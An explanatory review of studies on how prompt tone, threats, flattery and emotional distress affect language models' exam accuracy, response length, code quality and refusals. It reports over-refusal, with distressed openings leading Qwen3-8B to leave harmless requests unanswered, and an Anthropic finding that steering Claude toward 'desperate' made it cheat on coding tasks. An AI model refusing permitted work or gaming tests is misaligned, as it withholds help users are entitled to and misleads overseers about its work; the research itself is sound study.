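| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
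| Japanese | Swallow 70B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 38.6 | 33.3 |

(A perfect score on the Chinese exam was below 100, because Yin and colleagues used only part of it, so the Chinese figures are comparable only with one another.)

The abusive prompt scored below the curt one in eight of the nine rows. The politest prompt beat the plain order in only four rows, and extra courtesy was as likely to lower the score as to raise it. GPT-4, the strongest model, scored at most two points lower with the abusive prompt than with the curt one.

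Llama 2's fall to 28.4% is by far the largest. That score is close to the 25% that guessing would give, but the model probably wasn't guessing. Much of the fall may be due to refusals, which count as wrong answers in an exam. In another part of the study, where models had to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, Llama 2 often refused to answer the abusive prompt.

A comparison with Llama 2's base model, which was trained only to predict text, supports this. The base model scored 54.7% with the politest prompt and 51.2% with the abusive one, a drop of 3.5 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that most of the chat model's sensitivity came from its later training, which included preference training. They had to adapt the prompts for the base model, so the two models did not receive exactly the same text.

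The prompts differed in more than tone from level to level. The abusive prompt contained both an insult and a threat. The politest English prompt told the model that it didn't "need to provide any reasons", while the level 3 prompt said that it "cannot give any reasons". The marking counted an answer as correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in the text, so if the polite wording led a model to discuss several options, the model had more chances to mention the right one.

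Each politeness level also had only one wording. GPT-4's best English score, 79.1%, came with the plain order "Answer the question down below", and its worst, 73.9%, came with level 3, "You are required to answer the question down below". Since these two commands differ by about five points and neither contains an insult, a difference of that size between a polite prompt and a rude one isn't good evidence that tone affects accuracy.

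Yin and colleagues also conclude that the best level of politeness depends on the language. GPT-3.5 did best with the politest prompt in English, a moderately polite one in Chinese and the curt one in Japanese. In Chinese, it scored 2.4 points lower with the politest prompt than with the second-politest, and the researchers suggest this is because Chinese exam questions rarely contain such courtesies. But the instructions in those two prompts also differed, since the model "may" give only the option number in the politest and "need only" do so in the second-politest. The exams and the wording of the prompts also varied between languages, so culture is only one possible reason for the different patterns.

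### Small losses in the humanities

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three later models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, on 1,446 questions. The questions covered three sciences (anatomy, astronomy and college biology) and three humanities subjects (US history, philosophy and professional law). The neutral version was the question alone, and the very polite and very rude versions added prefixes from Dobariya and Kumar's 2025 test. The models answered each question ten times with a single letter.

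Cai and colleagues averaged the ten runs for each question and calculated confidence intervals across questions, so their intervals do indicate whether a result would hold for other questions in the same subject. Only four of the 54 comparisons within subjects were significant:

| Model and subject | Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, philosophy | Neutral minus very rude | +3.1 | 0.8 to 5.4 |
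| GPT-4o mini, philosophy | Very polite minus neutral | −2.1 | −3.8 to −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, philosophy | Neutral minus very rude | +3.2 | 0.9 to 5.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, law | Neutral minus very rude | +1.9 | 0.1 to 3.8 |

If tone had no real effect, about three of the 54 comparisons would still come out significant by chance, and none of these four would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-4o mini answered philosophy questions more accurately when they came without an insult or a courtesy, which could mean that any added sentence lowered its accuracy.

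Pooling the three subjects in each field gave 18 comparisons, of which three were significant. In the clearest, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower in the humanities with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. The interval for this difference, 0.7 to 3.1 points, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0015, which stays below 0.05 after multiplying by 18. This is reasonable evidence that mild insults made the model slightly worse at these subjects.

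Cai and colleagues compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones 36 times, and the very rude prompts did worse in 27 cases and better in five. The comparisons overlap because each set of answers to very rude prompts appears in two of them, but the pattern suggests that rudeness generally lowers accuracy slightly, typically by about a point. The results don't suggest that courtesy helps, since the only significant difference between very polite and neutral prompts was in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini did worse with very polite prompts.

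### Seven tones and 570 questions

In May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar published a larger test alongside the re-run of their 50 questions. They took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added two extreme tones, sycophantic and threatening. One flattering prefix told the model "you are never wrong", and one threat read "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Neutral prompts had no prefix. Four models answered with a single letter, and the figures are average accuracy over ten runs:

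| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80.8% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 60.5% |
| Very polite | 81.0% | 80.3% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Polite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% |
| Neutral | 81.3% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 70.9% |
| Rude | 81.0% | 79.8% | 90.3% | 72.5% |
| Very rude | 81.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| Threatening | 79.3% | 71.2% | 90.7% | 64.2% |

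The accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, fell by 11.1 points, or about 63 questions, when the prompts were threatening. The choice of questions can't plausibly explain this drop. Even if half of all the questions had switched between right and wrong from one tone to the other, the drop would be nearly four standard errors from zero.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy also fell compared with neutral prompts, by 10.4 points with flattery, 6.7 with threats and 3.9 with very rude prompts. Dobariya and Kumar applied McNemar's test to individual questions, with the Holm correction, and found all three losses significant. The small gains from polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts were not significant. Flattery may have lowered accuracy partly by lengthening the prompt, since one flattering prefix had 31 words and the neutral prompts had no prefix.

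Tone changed the other two models' scores by about two points or less. Threats gave GPT-4o its lowest score and Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest. Both differences from neutral were significant across runs, but they amount to about twelve and eight questions out of 570, and the published tests don't show whether they would hold for a different set of questions.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches models between modes of reasoning. They propose that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more intensively, while GPT-5-nano treats hostility as a possible attempt to bypass its safety rules and devotes its effort to checking for that. They call these modes speculative, and their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% across tones. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5-nano sometimes replied to the death threats with something other than a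 letter, which the marking program would count as wrong. Publishing the number of replies without a valid letter would show how much of the fall in accuracy came from wrong answers.

The test also appeared to show large differences between subjects. Tone significantly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in 39 of the 57 subjects, and in the most sensitive, including professional law and formal logic, accuracy varied by 18 to 23 points. But each subject had only ten questions, so that is a difference of about two questions, and Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that the samples are too small to generalise from. Cai and colleagues tested the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 law questions and found no significant differences between tones. Its scores in the three tones were within 1.5 points of one another.

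### When the models reasoned step by step

Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions in seven tones, but told them to show their reasoning before choosing a letter. GPT-5-nano's scores now ranged only from 86.2% to 87.0%. This narrow range doesn't prove that reasoning removes the effect of tone.

| Model | Range across tones, May | Range across tones, July | Threat minus neutral, May | Threat minus neutral, July |
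|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points | 0.8 points | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | 3.0 points | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Reasoning is a plausible cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored between 85% and 88% in July, far above its May scores, so writing out the steps helped it. A model that reasons step by step may also depend less on the first few words of the prompt.

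However, the prefixes had also changed. The May threats included "You are the worst of all scumbags and deserve the most hatred", while the July threat was an impersonal warning that the model's environment would be "wiped and permanently terminated". The July flattery was shorter. Neutral prompts had no prefix in May but a 20-word instruction in July, which changes the baseline for every comparison. For the July test, Kumar and Dobariya also switched off the Gemini models' hidden thinking. They set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero for every model except GPT-5-nano. They report neither step for the May test.

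In the May results, whether a model is a reasoning model doesn't neatly predict how sensitive it is to tone. GPT-5-nano, a reasoning model that by default works through a problem in hidden text before it answers, was very sensitive to threats, while GPT-4o, which has no such hidden stage, barely reacted.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by running the May prefixes with the July instruction, and the July prefixes with single-letter answers. If GPT-5-nano's accuracy still fell ten points with the May threats when it showed its steps, the milder July threat would more likely explain the improvement.

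The effect of threats changed sign between the two tests for three of the four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest with neutral prompts in May and highest with them in July, and GPT-4o did the opposite. Advice to threaten Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been out of date within two months, although the model's name had not changed.

### Threats, tips and an email

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, set out to test Sergey Brin's claim that models do better under threat. They used the 198 PhD-level science questions from their earlier work on "please" and 100 engineering questions with ten options each. Five models answered every question 25 times under nine conditions. One condition was a baseline, and the other eight added a threat, a reward or a personal stake:

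- Three threats said that a wrong answer would make the user kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR.
- Two prompts offered a tip, of a thousand dollars or a trillion.
- One said "This is very important to my career!"
- One was an email between two people, which said that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right in all 100 trials.
- One told the model that it desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn a billion dollars for doing well.

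Fifteen of the 80 comparisons with the baseline were statistically significant, five on the science questions and ten on the engineering ones. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the prompts probably had an effect. Fourteen involved Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one involved o4-mini, a reasoning model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none.

The email lowered accuracy the most. Both Gemini models did much worse on the engineering questions, which Meincke and colleagues attribute to the models responding to the email instead of answering the question. Because the prompt left the task unclear, the drop is weak evidence of how hostility affects a model. A model is less likely to make this mistake when a user adds a threat to a clear question.

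The prompt with the cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly ten points, the only large gain for any model in the study. The prompt also called the model an expert on academic questions, told it to complete the task fully, and mentioned that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work. Any of these elements might have contributed to the gain.

Meincke and colleagues also report that the prompts changed accuracy on single questions by up to 36 percentage points. Chance could account for much of this variation, because they ran only 25 trials per prompt. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of 14 points, and the largest of 198 such differences would typically be close to 40. Their earlier report found swings of more than 60 points with 100 trials per prompt, which is stronger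 evidence that wording can matter for a particular question.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for nine of the fifteen significant results here, yet it was the only model without a significant effect in Cai and colleagues' test. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. A story about money or a shutdown may change a model's accuracy even if a mild insult doesn't, so calling a model robust to tone in general after testing one kind of prompt is risky.

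### Explanations for courtesy, rudeness and neither

People who think courtesy improves answers usually point to the training data. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, Nathan Bos, who studies relations between humans and AI at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that polite prompts may steer a model toward what it learned from more courteous, and so probably more credible, parts of the internet, while snarky prompts may steer it toward online arguments. This would explain why scores fell after abuse in Yin and colleagues' test and fell slightly after insults in Cai and colleagues'.

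It should also make polite prompts better than neutral ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The best support comes from Llama 2's base model, whose behaviour reflects its training text most directly. It scored 54.7% with the politest prompt, 52.3% with the plain order and 54.1% with the curt order, so even here courtesy had little advantage over curtness. Flattery, which is also a kind of courtesy, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite its worst score.

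Three small gains fit the argument that rudeness helps because pressure makes a model try harder: the original 50-question result, Gemini 2.5 Flash's good score under threat in May, and GPT-4o's score in July, which was 1.2 points higher with the rude prefix than with the neutral one. Two of the three did not recur when the same researchers tested the model again. GPT-4o's gain may have nothing to do with rudeness, because the neutral prefix included a request for "the single letter" while the standing instruction was to reason step by step.

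Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's written reasoning in July is also evidence against the idea of extra effort. Kumar and Dobariya looked at the 25 questions that the model got right after the neutral prefix and wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often by taking a shortcut. One question asked what angle would send a ball farthest from a cannon on a moving truck. After the rude prefix, the model applied the textbook rule of 45° and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant. After the neutral prefix, it compared the ranges and found that 49° sends the ball very slightly farther. The rude prefix included an instruction to answer immediately, which may be why the model took the shortcut.

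Another of the 25 was a damaged question containing only the words "Cultural homogenization", with options such as "1,2,3" and no list of what the numbers meant. After the rude prefix, the model replied that it couldn't determine the answer. After the neutral prefix, it invented a list and chose the option in the answer key. This counts as a loss from rudeness under the marking scheme, but the first reply would have served a user better.

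Most of the averages fit a third view, that tone has no general effect on accuracy. Tests of emotional prompts also support this view. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six test sets, and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy usually stayed close to the neutral baseline, especially for school mathematics and medical questions, but varied more on questions about everyday social situations.

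Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry" instead of "I am angry", changed accuracy only modestly on the medical questions. GPT-4o had written the sentences for the main test, so Zhao and colleagues also had four graduate students write their own for 250 medical questions, and found the same pattern. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also compared additions written by people with ones written by a language model. These expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, and none changed accuracy by more than about 2%.

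The average effect can be near zero even when effects differ from question to question. Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit these differences with a small program that picks an emotional opening for each new question, trained on records of which openings led a model to the right answer. The chosen openings gave more reliable gains than no emotion or the average fixed emotion. This suggests that some of the variation is predictable, but the emotion may not be what matters. Having the program choose among six unemotional sentences would test whether varied wording alone works as well.

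The results fit the view that everyday differences in tone change accuracy by a point or two at most, while extreme prompts can seriously disrupt some models. The view that tone has no effect can't explain the largest losses, which were in Llama 2, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All three losses occurred with extreme prompts, in tests that asked for an option without an explanation.

*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* suggests another way to reconcile the conflicting reports about rude prompts. Tone made some of its model graders stricter, which can raise or lower their agreement with people. This explanation works well for scores on a scale, but multiple-choice answers don't range from strict to lenient. For it to explain the exam results, tone would have to affect some equivalent tendency, such as a preference for certain option letters.

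### Newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them the cheaper versions, and there is little evidence on newer models. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) included Claude Opus 4.6, and neutral prompts had the highest average correctness across the models tested. But it tested coding and scored correctness from 1 to 10, so its figures aren't comparable with exam accuracy. Apart from Bennett's October 2026 comparison of polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models, accuracy tests of models from the second half of 2026 are hard to find.

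GPT-5-nano was much more sensitive to tone than GPT-4o, an earlier model, so GPT-4's stability in 2024 may not mean that stronger models are less sensitive. MMLU is also becoming too easy to show whether they are, so a test of the newest models would need harder questions.

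## Effects of prompt tone on length, code and conversation quality

Much of what people want from a chatbot cannot be checked against a correct answer. A program can count the words in a response, but a person or model has to judge whether the response is informative or well written, and tone can affect the score they give.

### Output length and cost

Length is the easiest outcome to measure, because no grader's taste comes into it. It also matters for cost, since companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. In their July 2026 test, Kumar and Dobariya recorded the average number of output tokens per question along with accuracy:

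| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that tone changed token use by as much as 44.3%. The figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral prefix and 2,195 after the polite one. The 44.3% is the reduction from the polite average. Relative to the neutral average, the polite prefix increased token use, and therefore the cost of the output, by 80%. For the other three models, the gap between the longest and shortest averages was 13% to 23% of the longest.

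The 44.3% is also less reliable than a figure from ten runs would usually be, because Flash Lite's results were identical in every run. A few very long responses can also raise an average. On the question about the cannon on a moving truck, Flash Lite wrote 435 tokens after the rude prefix and 10,358 after the neutral one. About 60 extra responses as long as the neutral one, out of 570, would produce the whole gap between polite and neutral. The median length would show whether the typical response changed.

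Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses, while polite and sycophantic language produces longer ones. The table mostly fits this, but it fits at least as well with the explanation that the models wrote less when asked to be brief or quick. The four neutral and hostile prefixes all asked for a short or instant answer, and none of the three courteous ones did. In every model, the courteous prefixes produced longer responses than the other four, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest responses after the threat.

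The neutral prefix helps separate the effect of hostility from that of requesting brevity, because it asks for a single letter without any hostility. Responses to it were about as short as those to the hostile prefixes, and in Flash Lite they were much shorter. This suggests that the requests for brevity caused much of the shortening, as Bennett's test of six models also indicated.

The tone that produced the shortest responses also differed by model. Three models responded most briefly to the rude prefix, while Flash Lite did so with the neutral one and wrote responses 35% longer with the rude one. With GPT-4o, the rude prefix gave the shortest responses and the highest accuracy. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it shortened responses by 75 tokens per question compared with the neutral prefix but lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 87.7%. Over 570 questions, that is about 14 fewer correct answers, or one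 for every 3,000 tokens saved.

Kumar and Dobariya also ranked the tones by correct answers per 100,000 output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with the rude prefix (121) than with the neutral one (113), because this measure favors short responses and doesn't deduct anything for wrong answers. It might be suitable for sorting millions of product reviews, but not for answering questions about drug doses.

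### Information in cooking conversations

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) measured both the length of responses and how much information they contained, since a longer response may just use more words. The study started from 30 typed conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from an assistant that a human secretly operated. Sixteen of the people were "hyperefficient" and typed little more than "next". Six were "engagement-seeking" and asked many questions, seven were "polite and engaged", and one was "hyperpolite". Nobody in these conversations was rude, so the researchers added an impolite profile, with insults such as "You idiot".

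One language model then played a user with one of these five profiles, and another played the cooking assistant. The assistant was one of three small open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. This produced 18,000 conversations about six recipes. To check the simulation, two linguists read 50 trial conversations and identified the intended profile in 92% and 96% of them. A DeepSeek model counted the separate useful facts in the assistant's replies. These are the average words and facts per recipe step:

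| User profile | DeepSeek 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-seeking | 76.9 words, 2.16 facts | 69.8 words, 2.26 facts | 57.5 words, 2.02 facts |
| Hyperpolite | 69.9 words, 2.03 facts | 67.9 words, 2.11 facts | 53.0 words, 1.93 facts |
| Impolite | 66.2 words, 1.73 facts | 63.2 words, 2.11 facts | 44.4 words, 1.63 facts |
| Polite and engaged | 50.2 words, 1.87 facts | 53.2 words, 2.03 facts | 38.3 words, 1.68 facts |
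| Hyperefficient | 42.6 words, 1.59 facts | 42.8 words, 1.87 facts | 30.3 words, 1.46 facts |

Engagement-seeking users received 63% to 89% more words than hyperefficient ones, but only 21% to 38% more facts. Courtesy is probably not the main reason, because the profiles also differ in what the users asked for. The simulated user could ask up to two questions at each step, and someone who asks two gets more text than someone who types "next".

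The order of the rows doesn't follow politeness either. All three models gave impolite users replies 16% to 32% longer than those they gave polite and engaged users. (A summary sentence in the paper has this the other way round, but the paper's figures are clear.) Yet impolite users got fewer facts from DeepSeek, slightly more from Llama, and about the same number from Qwen. A complaint like "This is irrelevant!" may draw an apology or a justification, which adds length but no facts about cooking. The conversations are public, so anyone could check this.

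Elsweiler and colleagues also report that impolite users got up to 48% fewer facts per watt-hour. This percentage has the same problem as the 44.3%. DeepSeek gave polite and engaged users 1.98 facts per watt-hour and impolite users 1.33, which means impolite users got only 33% fewer, although polite users got 49% more.

The differences in fact counts, unlike those in word counts, could have come from the model that did the counting. It read only the assistant's replies, so an insult from the user could not bias it directly, but an apologetic reply might have. On 158 steps that people also counted, its counts correlated with theirs at 0.70, almost as well as the two people's counts correlated with each other (0.73). It was off by 0.8 facts on average, which is more than the largest difference between any two profiles. Random errors cancel out over thousands of conversations, but errors that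 depend on the tone of the reply would not. Publishing the model's errors separately for each profile would show whether tone affected its counts.

### Code under pressure

Code is easier to evaluate than prose because running it shows whether it works. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote prompt templates based on eight tactics that people use on coworkers, such as reasoned argument, flattery, offers of exchange, and pressure. They used the templates to give five open-weight models tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. Across about 180,000 responses, pressure, and urgency in particular, was associated with less correct and less secure code.

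These benchmarks use tests to check whether code is correct, so a grader's taste can't explain the loss of correctness. The cause might still have little to do with tone, because a prompt that stresses urgency also implies that a quick solution will do. A calm prompt with the same deadline would show whether the urgent tone itself matters.

Deaconu and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 samples of workers, which found that pressure also backfires on people. Their explanation for the effect on models is that models learn from human writing what kind of text tends to follow each kind of request, and a demanding request may tend to precede a short, hasty response. They don't infer that models feel pressured.

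Research by Anthropic points to another possible mechanism. According to *Does it matter if you’re polite to Claude?*, the researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude that correspond to emotion words. When they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", Claude took more shortcuts in programming tasks and sometimes tried to cheat. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" reduced the cheating. But the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly, and an urgent sentence in a prompt may have a much weaker effect or none.

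Jagannathan and Mirchandani compared tones more directly, on coding models that included Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. Correctness averaged 5.88 out of 10 with neutral prompts. The other tones lowered it by only about half a point at most, to about 5.8 with threats (1.5% lower), 5.6 with polite prompts (4.7% lower) and 5.35 with sarcasm (9.0% lower).

Some of the behavioural changes look far larger. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, rose 82.5% when prompts were sarcastic and 36.4% when they were polite. Defensiveness rose 52.9% when prompts contained threats. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. An 82.5% rise could take a score from 1.2 to 2.2, which few users would notice, or from 4 to 7.3, which would be a major change in the assistant's behaviour.

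The abstract doesn't state the number of prompts or whether people or a model did the scoring, and the result depends on both. With few prompts, a half-point difference could be chance. A grader who saw the user's message could also have produced much of the pattern. For example, a user might write "Oh, brilliant, another function that crashes", and the model might reply "You're right, I'm sorry, here is a fix." That reply may look like grovelling after sarcasm, but like ordinary manners after a plain bug report. If the grader also marks the code down slightly, sarcasm appears to harm correctness too.

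Running the code against tests would remove this doubt about correctness. For sycophancy, the graders could score each reply next to the neutral version of the prompt. Until someone runs these checks, the study is weak evidence that sarcasm or courtesy makes code worse, although there is no downside to following its advice to write neutral prompts.

AI companies have given similar advice about forceful wording. OpenAI's April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 told developers to start without all-caps text, bribes or tips, and to add them only if needed, because the model might take them too strictly. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, suggested replacing phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" with a plain instruction, because the newer model might otherwise overuse the tool. This advice concerns emphasis, not insults, but it implies that forceful wording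 can make a model apply one instruction at the expense of the others.

### Quality scores in three languages

Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts improved the quality of responses by up to 11%, and that the best tone depends on the language. They gave the 1,500 PLUM prompts to five models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3). Each model answered every prompt with no earlier conversation, after polite messages, and after impolite ones, for a total of 22,500 responses.

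Small classifiers and formulas, not people or model graders, scored these responses on eight properties from 0 to 1, and the quality score is the average. The properties are the similarity of neighbouring sentences, grammar, variety of topics, fit with the prompt, similarity to the earlier messages, absence of toxic language, conciseness, and readability. The score doesn't measure whether a response is true, so a fluent false answer could score as well as a correct one.

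Averaging the published scores over the five models gives this picture:

| Manner of the prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness (friendly) | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Negative politeness (deferential) | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Positive impoliteness | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Negative impoliteness | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Bald-on-record (blunt) | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

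In English, blunt commands scored highest, and both kinds of politeness scored slightly lower than both kinds of rudeness. So the 11% can't be a general benefit of polite English prompts. It seems to come from the earlier messages, since Llama scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one, a difference of 10.6%. When Mehta and colleagues compared the tone of the prompts themselves, Llama's best English score, 0.652, came from prompts that used positive impoliteness.

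Like a grader, a scoring formula can be biased by tone, and this could account for part of the effect of earlier messages. One of the eight measures gives a response a higher score the more it resembles the user's earlier messages. A helpful explanation of photosynthesis probably resembles a string of courteous questions more than a string of insults, so the score could fall even if the response stayed word for word the same. Mehta and colleagues found that impolite conversations mainly lowered this measure and the one for grammar. Recalculating the average without the similarity measure would show how much of the 10.6% remains.

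The differences between languages are hard to interpret. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with positive impoliteness, the clearest pattern in the data. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a Spanish preference for direct, expressive speech. They attribute the success of deferential prompts in Hindi to a tradition of indirectness, but only Claude and Llama did best with deference. GPT-4o mini did best with friendly prompts, Gemini with blunt ones, and DeepSeek with negative impoliteness.

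The columns differ in more than culture. The prompts in each language were written separately, the readability formula uses constants meant for English sentences and syllables, and the grammar classifier was trained on English examples. The low Hindi scores may therefore reflect the tools more than the responses. Having Hindi and Spanish speakers compare pairs of responses, without knowing the prompts' tone, would better test whether the best tone varies by language.

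### Swearing and unsolved problems

In late 2026, several news stories presented rudeness as a cause of bad answers. Caddy (2026), in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, told TechRadar readers that rudeness could be making a chatbot's answers worse. NEWStalk 870 reported that complaints with profanity are less likely to be resolved, and concluded that abuse makes a chatbot perform worse. The claim about complaints comes from Searchable's comparison of chats with and without insults. That comparison can't show that insults caused the worse results, because people often swear after a chatbot has already made a mistake.

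Some people also swear because a chatbot has refused to help. According to 葉, 8% of the hostile messages followed a refusal or a lecture. A chatbot that has refused a request on safety grounds is unlikely to fulfill it whether or not the user swears, so these cases also lower the success rate of people who swear.

The news stories don't explain how Searchable decided that a problem was fixed, and the method it used could also create a difference. If the company relied on users' next messages, it could have missed successes among people who swear, who may be less likely to reply "thanks, that worked". If a model grader read the conversations, the insults might have led it to judge the same outcome more harshly.

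A controlled version would take conversations in which a chatbot has just made a mistake and continue each one twice, once with a neutral message such as "The total is wrong, you left out the tax" and once with a rude one such as "The total is wrong, you idiot, you left out the tax". A program could then check whether the new total is right. Both messages identify the mistake, which real complaints often fail to do. NEWStalk 870 itself advises readers to state exactly what went wrong and skip any preamble, polite or rude.

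## Effects of tone and emotion on refusals and other safety behaviour

Tone can also affect whether a chatbot answers a request. A user who writes "I'm panicking" before a harmless question may get sympathy and advice to see a therapist instead of an answer. Tests on two small open-weight models suggest this happens, although the main reported figures probably exaggerate how often.

### Why a safety test needs two rates

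A safety test should measure both the share of harmless requests that a model leaves unanswered and the share of harmful requests that it answers, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by answering everything and on the second by refusing everything. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in a neutral tone and 96% in a rude one, but rudeness also triples its refusals of harmless questions like "How do I kill a Python process?" A test that included only harmful requests would show the improvement and miss the extra refusals of harmless ones.

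Refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise and fall together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to write hate speech to declining a request too incomplete to answer. Each kind had its own pattern of activity inside the model, but strengthening any of these patterns made the model refuse more harmful and more harmless requests. The choice of pattern mainly affected how the model worded the refusal.

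Testers also have to decide which requests count as unanswered. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. A program that searches for "I can't" would miss such a response. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests, so the model never responded to them. A tester should report such cases separately, because they don't show how the model itself reacts to tone.

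### Distress before a harmless request

The most direct test of distress is *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), which used 512 requests, half harmless and half harmful, from four published safety tests. Many of the harmless ones look suspicious, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. The researchers wrote two versions of each request, identical except for the opening. One opening was calm, such as "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." The other expressed distress, such as "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed."

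The test used 48 pairs of openings, one distressed and one calm, in six styles ranging from explicit statements of anxiety to physical symptoms. A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated the distressed openings 2.73 points higher for distress than the calm ones on a five-point scale. They also checked 64 pairs of complete prompts and found none in which the opening changed the request or made it more or less harmful. The calm openings keep the length similar, but the test had no version without an opening, so it can't show whether calm statements made the models more willing to answer than usual.

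Miao and colleagues used half of the requests to develop a correction and the other half, 128 harmless and 128 harmful, to measure the results:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, calm | Llama 3.1 8B, distressed | Qwen3-8B, calm | Qwen3-8B, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests unanswered | 18.2% | 21.4% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Distress made the models less helpful with harmless requests but no safer with harmful ones, which they already refused almost always. Other research has found that persuasion and stress can make some models answer more harmful requests, so these models may not refuse as reliably under other kinds of emotional pressure.

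The rise on Llama is too small to establish an effect. The results for each source imply that the number of unanswered harmless requests went from 22 to 25 out of 128. Even if three requests changed from answered to unanswered and none changed back, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. On Qwen the number went from 8 to 27. In the least favourable case, where none of the original 8 were among the 27, the test gives a p-value of 0.002. Distress therefore almost certainly changed how Qwen responded.

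The finding that Qwen refused more is less certain. The rates come from a program that looks for refusal phrases and counts every response that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even one like "I'm sorry you're so anxious. Here's the story you wanted". Distressed requests tend to get sympathetic openings like this, so the program probably makes more mistakes on them than on calm ones.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also sorted the responses to the 128 distressed harmless requests by content:

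| Response | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68 | 49 |
| Sympathy and an answer | 30 | 61 |
| Sympathy without an answer | 5 | 10 |
| Explicit refusal | 25 | 8 |

By this count, Qwen left 18 requests unanswered, so at least nine of the 27 responses that the program flagged were answers. Only eight responses were explicit refusals, the same number that the program flagged among the calm requests. If the program was right about the calm requests, distress raised the number of unanswered requests from 8 to 18. That increase is still large, but about half the published one. Sorting the responses to calm requests in the same way would show the actual increase.

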